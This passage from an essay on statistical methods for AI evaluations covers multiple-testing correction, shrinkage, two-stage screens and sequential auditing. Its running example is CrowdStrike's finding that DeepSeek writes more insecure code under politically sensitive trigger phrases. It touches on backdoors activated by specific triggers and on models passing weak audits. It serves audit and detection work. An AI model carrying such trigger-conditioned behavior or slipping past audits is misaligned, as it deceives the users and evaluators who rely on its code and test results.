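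An evaluator who expects effects in only a few phrases, or in both directions, could first test whether the phrases differ at all. Mandujano Reyes recommends such a test before any pairwise comparisons. For the six models, it gave a p-value of 0.0005 with scores matched by question and 0.013 without matching, so matching matters for this test too.

The persona study shows how useful one planned test of whether personas generally lower the score could have been. All 18 personas scored below the neutral prompt, but every comparison used the same neutral run, so a lucky neutral run would make every persona look worse. The published differences average about 1.7 points. Roughly 110 problems changed verdict in a typical comparison, which implies a standard error of about 0.7 points for the average, nearly all of it from the neutral run. The resulting p-value of about 0.02 is moderate evidence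 that personas in general lower the score, and it needs no correction for multiple testing if the researchers had planned the test. More neutral runs would have been the most efficient way to strengthen this evidence.

Requiring success on every measure needs no correction either. An auditor might claim an effect only if both exploits and expert reviewers find more insecure code. This can't inflate the false positive rate, but it lowers power. If two measures are independent and each has 80% power, the chance that both succeed is 64%.

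### Shrinking the estimates instead

A hierarchical model treats the phrases as members of a population and estimates how much their true effects vary. It then pulls each measured effect toward the average, more strongly when the measurements are noisy. In its simplest form,

estimate = average + [*τ*² / (*τ*² + SE²)] × (measured effect − average)

where *τ* is the standard deviation of the true effects. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a paper on shortening evaluations, calls this partial pooling and describes it as more stable than either treating items separately or lumping them together.

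For the 18 personas, the measured effects have a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, and chance in each persona's own run would produce about 0.7. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of about 0.5 for real differences, so the formula keeps about 37% of each persona's distance from the average. The largest drop, 3.6 points, shrinks to about 2.4. Shrinkage can't correct an error in the neutral run, which all 18 comparisons share.

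Some evaluators already use these models. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting them to evaluation data. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that the models gave less biased estimates on question-answering benchmarks than methods that ignored the structure of the data. In tests of agents, their estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount and type of data than a resampling method's.

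The argument for replacing correction with shrinkage is that multiple testing does harm mainly by producing extreme estimates, which shrinkage makes less extreme. If the statistical model describes the spread of effects correctly, its estimate for the worst phrase is right on average, even though the evaluator chose that phrase because it looked worst. Testing more phrases can also improve the estimate of the spread, whereas under a Bonferroni correction it only makes the threshold stricter.

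But the model may describe the spread incorrectly. Suppose 119 phrases do nothing and one adds 8 points. The standard deviation of the true effects is then only about 0.7 points, and with the 2.5-point standard error of CrowdStrike's arms, the formula would shrink an 8-point measurement to less than 1 point. A backdoor (hidden behavior that one specific trigger activates) would produce this pattern. It helps to allow for rare large effects and to separate political phrases from harmless ones, but the conclusion then depends on the modeler's choices. If those choices are wrong, shrinkage gives no guarantee about the familywise error rate.

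It therefore makes more sense to use both a planned, corrected test to support the main claim and a hierarchical model to estimate the size of each phrase's effect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of AI help with laboratory tasks, modeled its five tasks both independently and with partial pooling. Doing the same for triggers would show how much the estimates depend on the pooling.

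### Why the largest effect shrinks on repetition

Correcting p-values doesn't correct the estimated sizes of the effects that pass, and strict thresholds make the exaggeration worse. Suppose a phrase raises the vulnerable share from 19% to 23%. With 250 responses per arm, it can pass the Bonferroni threshold for 120 tests only if the measured shift is at least about 14 points. Any published success would overstate the true 4-point effect more than threefold.

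Searching for the best prompt has the same problem. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tuned prompts for 11 open-weight models on math and law questions. When the best prompt was chosen and scored on the same questions, its score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the paper's reference value, depending on the subject and the search method. Part of that gap is real, because the reference averages over several prompts instead of choosing one. Choosing the prompt on half of the questions and scoring it on the other half gave results between 0.4 points below the reference and 1.7 above. Reusing the questions therefore probably added between 0.2 and 1.8 points.

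To avoid false alarms when testing many triggers, the evaluator picks the worst phrase from the first experiment, discards that experiment's responses, and collects new ones both with and without the phrase. Only one phrase is now being tested, so the test can use the full 5% significance level, and the selection doesn't bias the new estimate. The new sample should be large enough to detect a smaller effect than the first experiment found. At a baseline of 19%, halving the expected shift from 8.2 to 4.1 points raises the required sample from about 410 responses per arm to about 1,550.

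Planning the two stages together can give a much better chance of detecting a real trigger than one big experiment with the same budget. Suppose one of 120 phrases raises the rate from 19% to 27.2% and the others do nothing. With 250 responses per version and a Bonferroni correction, a single experiment has only about a 9% chance of detecting it. The evaluator could instead spend half of the budget on a screen with 125 responses per version, then collect 2,500 new responses for each of the five phrases with the highest rates and for the plain prompt. The real trigger would reach the second stage about 70% of the time and would almost certainly pass the test there, which needs a correction for only five comparisons.

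### Repeated looks and new model versions

Evaluators often check their results as the responses arrive and stop when the difference becomes significant. Five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level raise the chance of a false positive to about 14%, and ten raise it to about 19%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that someone who keeps checking forever is certain to get a significant result eventually, even if there is no effect.

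Drug trials limit false alarms from repeated looks at the data through **alpha spending**, which divides the 5% false-alarm rate between the looks. One common scheme, O'Brien-Fleming, requires very strong evidence to stop a trial early. With five looks, its p-value thresholds are about 0.000005, 0.001, 0.009, 0.02 and 0.04. The last is close to the usual 0.05, so allowing early stopping reduces power only slightly. Another scheme, Pocock, uses about 0.016 at every look, which makes it easier to stop early but harder to reach significance at the last look. Alpha spending suits a trigger experiment with a fixed maximum size and expensive scoring, such as expert review.

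**Always-valid tests** let the evaluator check the results after every response and stop at any time. Zhou and colleagues explain them as betting. The evaluator starts with one unit of money and bets against the claim that there is no effect, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. If the claim is true, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%, so reaching 20 counts as significant.

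For a trigger, the evaluator could run each task once with the phrase and once without, and bet only when the verdict changes. McNemar's test also uses only the changed verdicts. An evaluator who suspects that 60% of changes are for the worse multiplies the money by 1.2 after each change for the worse and by 0.8 after each change for the better. If the suspicion is correct, the money takes about 150 changed verdicts on average to reach 20. The freedom to stop at any point lowers the chance of detecting a real effect. Within 150 changes, the money would reach 20 just over 60% of the time, while an ordinary one-sided test planned for that number would have about 80% power.

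*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a related method, the confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals that, with, say, 95% probability, all contain the true value. An evaluator can watch the interval and stop when it is narrow enough. A confidence sequence may be more useful than a test when the aim is to rule out a meaningful effect.

The betting method also lets the auditor switch between phrases as results come in, which a normal test does not allow. But if the money carries over from phrase to phrase, a success shows only that at least one phrase has an effect. To identify which one, the auditor needs a separate account for each phrase, and with 120 phrases an account would have to reach 2,400 units to match a Bonferroni correction. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a model can pass because the auditor was bad at finding failures.

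Testing each new model version adds another chance of a false alarm. An auditor who tests one harmless phrase on 12 successive versions at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. If nobody knows how many versions there will be, the auditor can test the first at the 2.5% level, the second at 1.25%, and so on, so that the levels never add up to more than 5%. But the later tests soon become very strict. It may be better to treat each release as a separate audit with its own 5% level and say so, especially if customers will use the result only to decide about that release.

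A comparison shouldn't pool responses from different versions of a model as though they came from the same version. An update could remove the effect or create it, and if the newer version produced a larger share of the responses with the trigger than of those without it, the comparison would also measure the update.

### The charge of cherry-picking

In a Lawfare newsletter published a week after CrowdStrike's report, *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, Uren (2025) called the finding genuinely concerning but suspected that CrowdStrike was "cherry-picking particularly egregious results". The report gave a rate for an industrial control system in Tibet, but none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in other settings, and Uren assumed that the missing rates were not as bad.

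It is reasonable to suspect that CrowdStrike chose the Tibet figure because it was the largest, though nobody outside the company can confirm this. CrowdStrike writes that political topics raise the likelihood of severe flaws "by up to 50%", and the Tibet figure is its example of an increase that size. This suggests it was the largest shift among the politically sensitive prompts. If so, it was the worst of 72 combinations of six phrases and 12 contexts. Even if none of the combinations had a real effect, the worst of the 72 would look at least 8.2 points worse than the plain prompt about 20% of the time. However, the Islamic State figure in earlier press reports was much higher, and CrowdStrike left it out of its account. A company that wanted only the most alarming number would have used that one, although it would have fitted a story about Chinese politics less well.

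Uren reports that Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman who had sponsored a bill to ban DeepSeek from US government devices, cited the research as evidence that the Chinese Communist Party would use any tool to undermine American security. The published numbers can't support a claim about intent, and CrowdStrike itself thought deliberate sabotage was unlikely.

Preregistration would have answered much of the criticism. Before collecting any responses, CrowdStrike could have published a dated plan that specified the main comparison, the score at which code counts as vulnerable, how refusals would be treated, the number of responses and the correction for multiple comparisons. If the plan had made an industrial control system in Tibet the main test, the difference between 27.2% and 19% would have been significant without any correction for the other 119 versions. If the main test had been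 the average across all the sensitive phrases, the company would have had to report that average, whatever its size.

Researchers who set a plan can still explore the data afterwards. FDA does not ask for corrections to exploratory outcomes, because companies generally don't use them to support conclusions. An earlier draft of the guidance, quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, described attempts to rescue a failed trial with new analyses as "data-dredging", but said such analyses could suggest hypotheses for later trials. The Tibet result could reasonably be used to suggest a hypothesis for a later test.

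CrowdStrike could still answer Uren's question directly by publishing the rate, the number of refusals and the task-level scores for all 121 versions. Preregistration cannot be done after the fact, and it would not have shown whether the model judge was accurate or whether the plain prompt was the right comparison.
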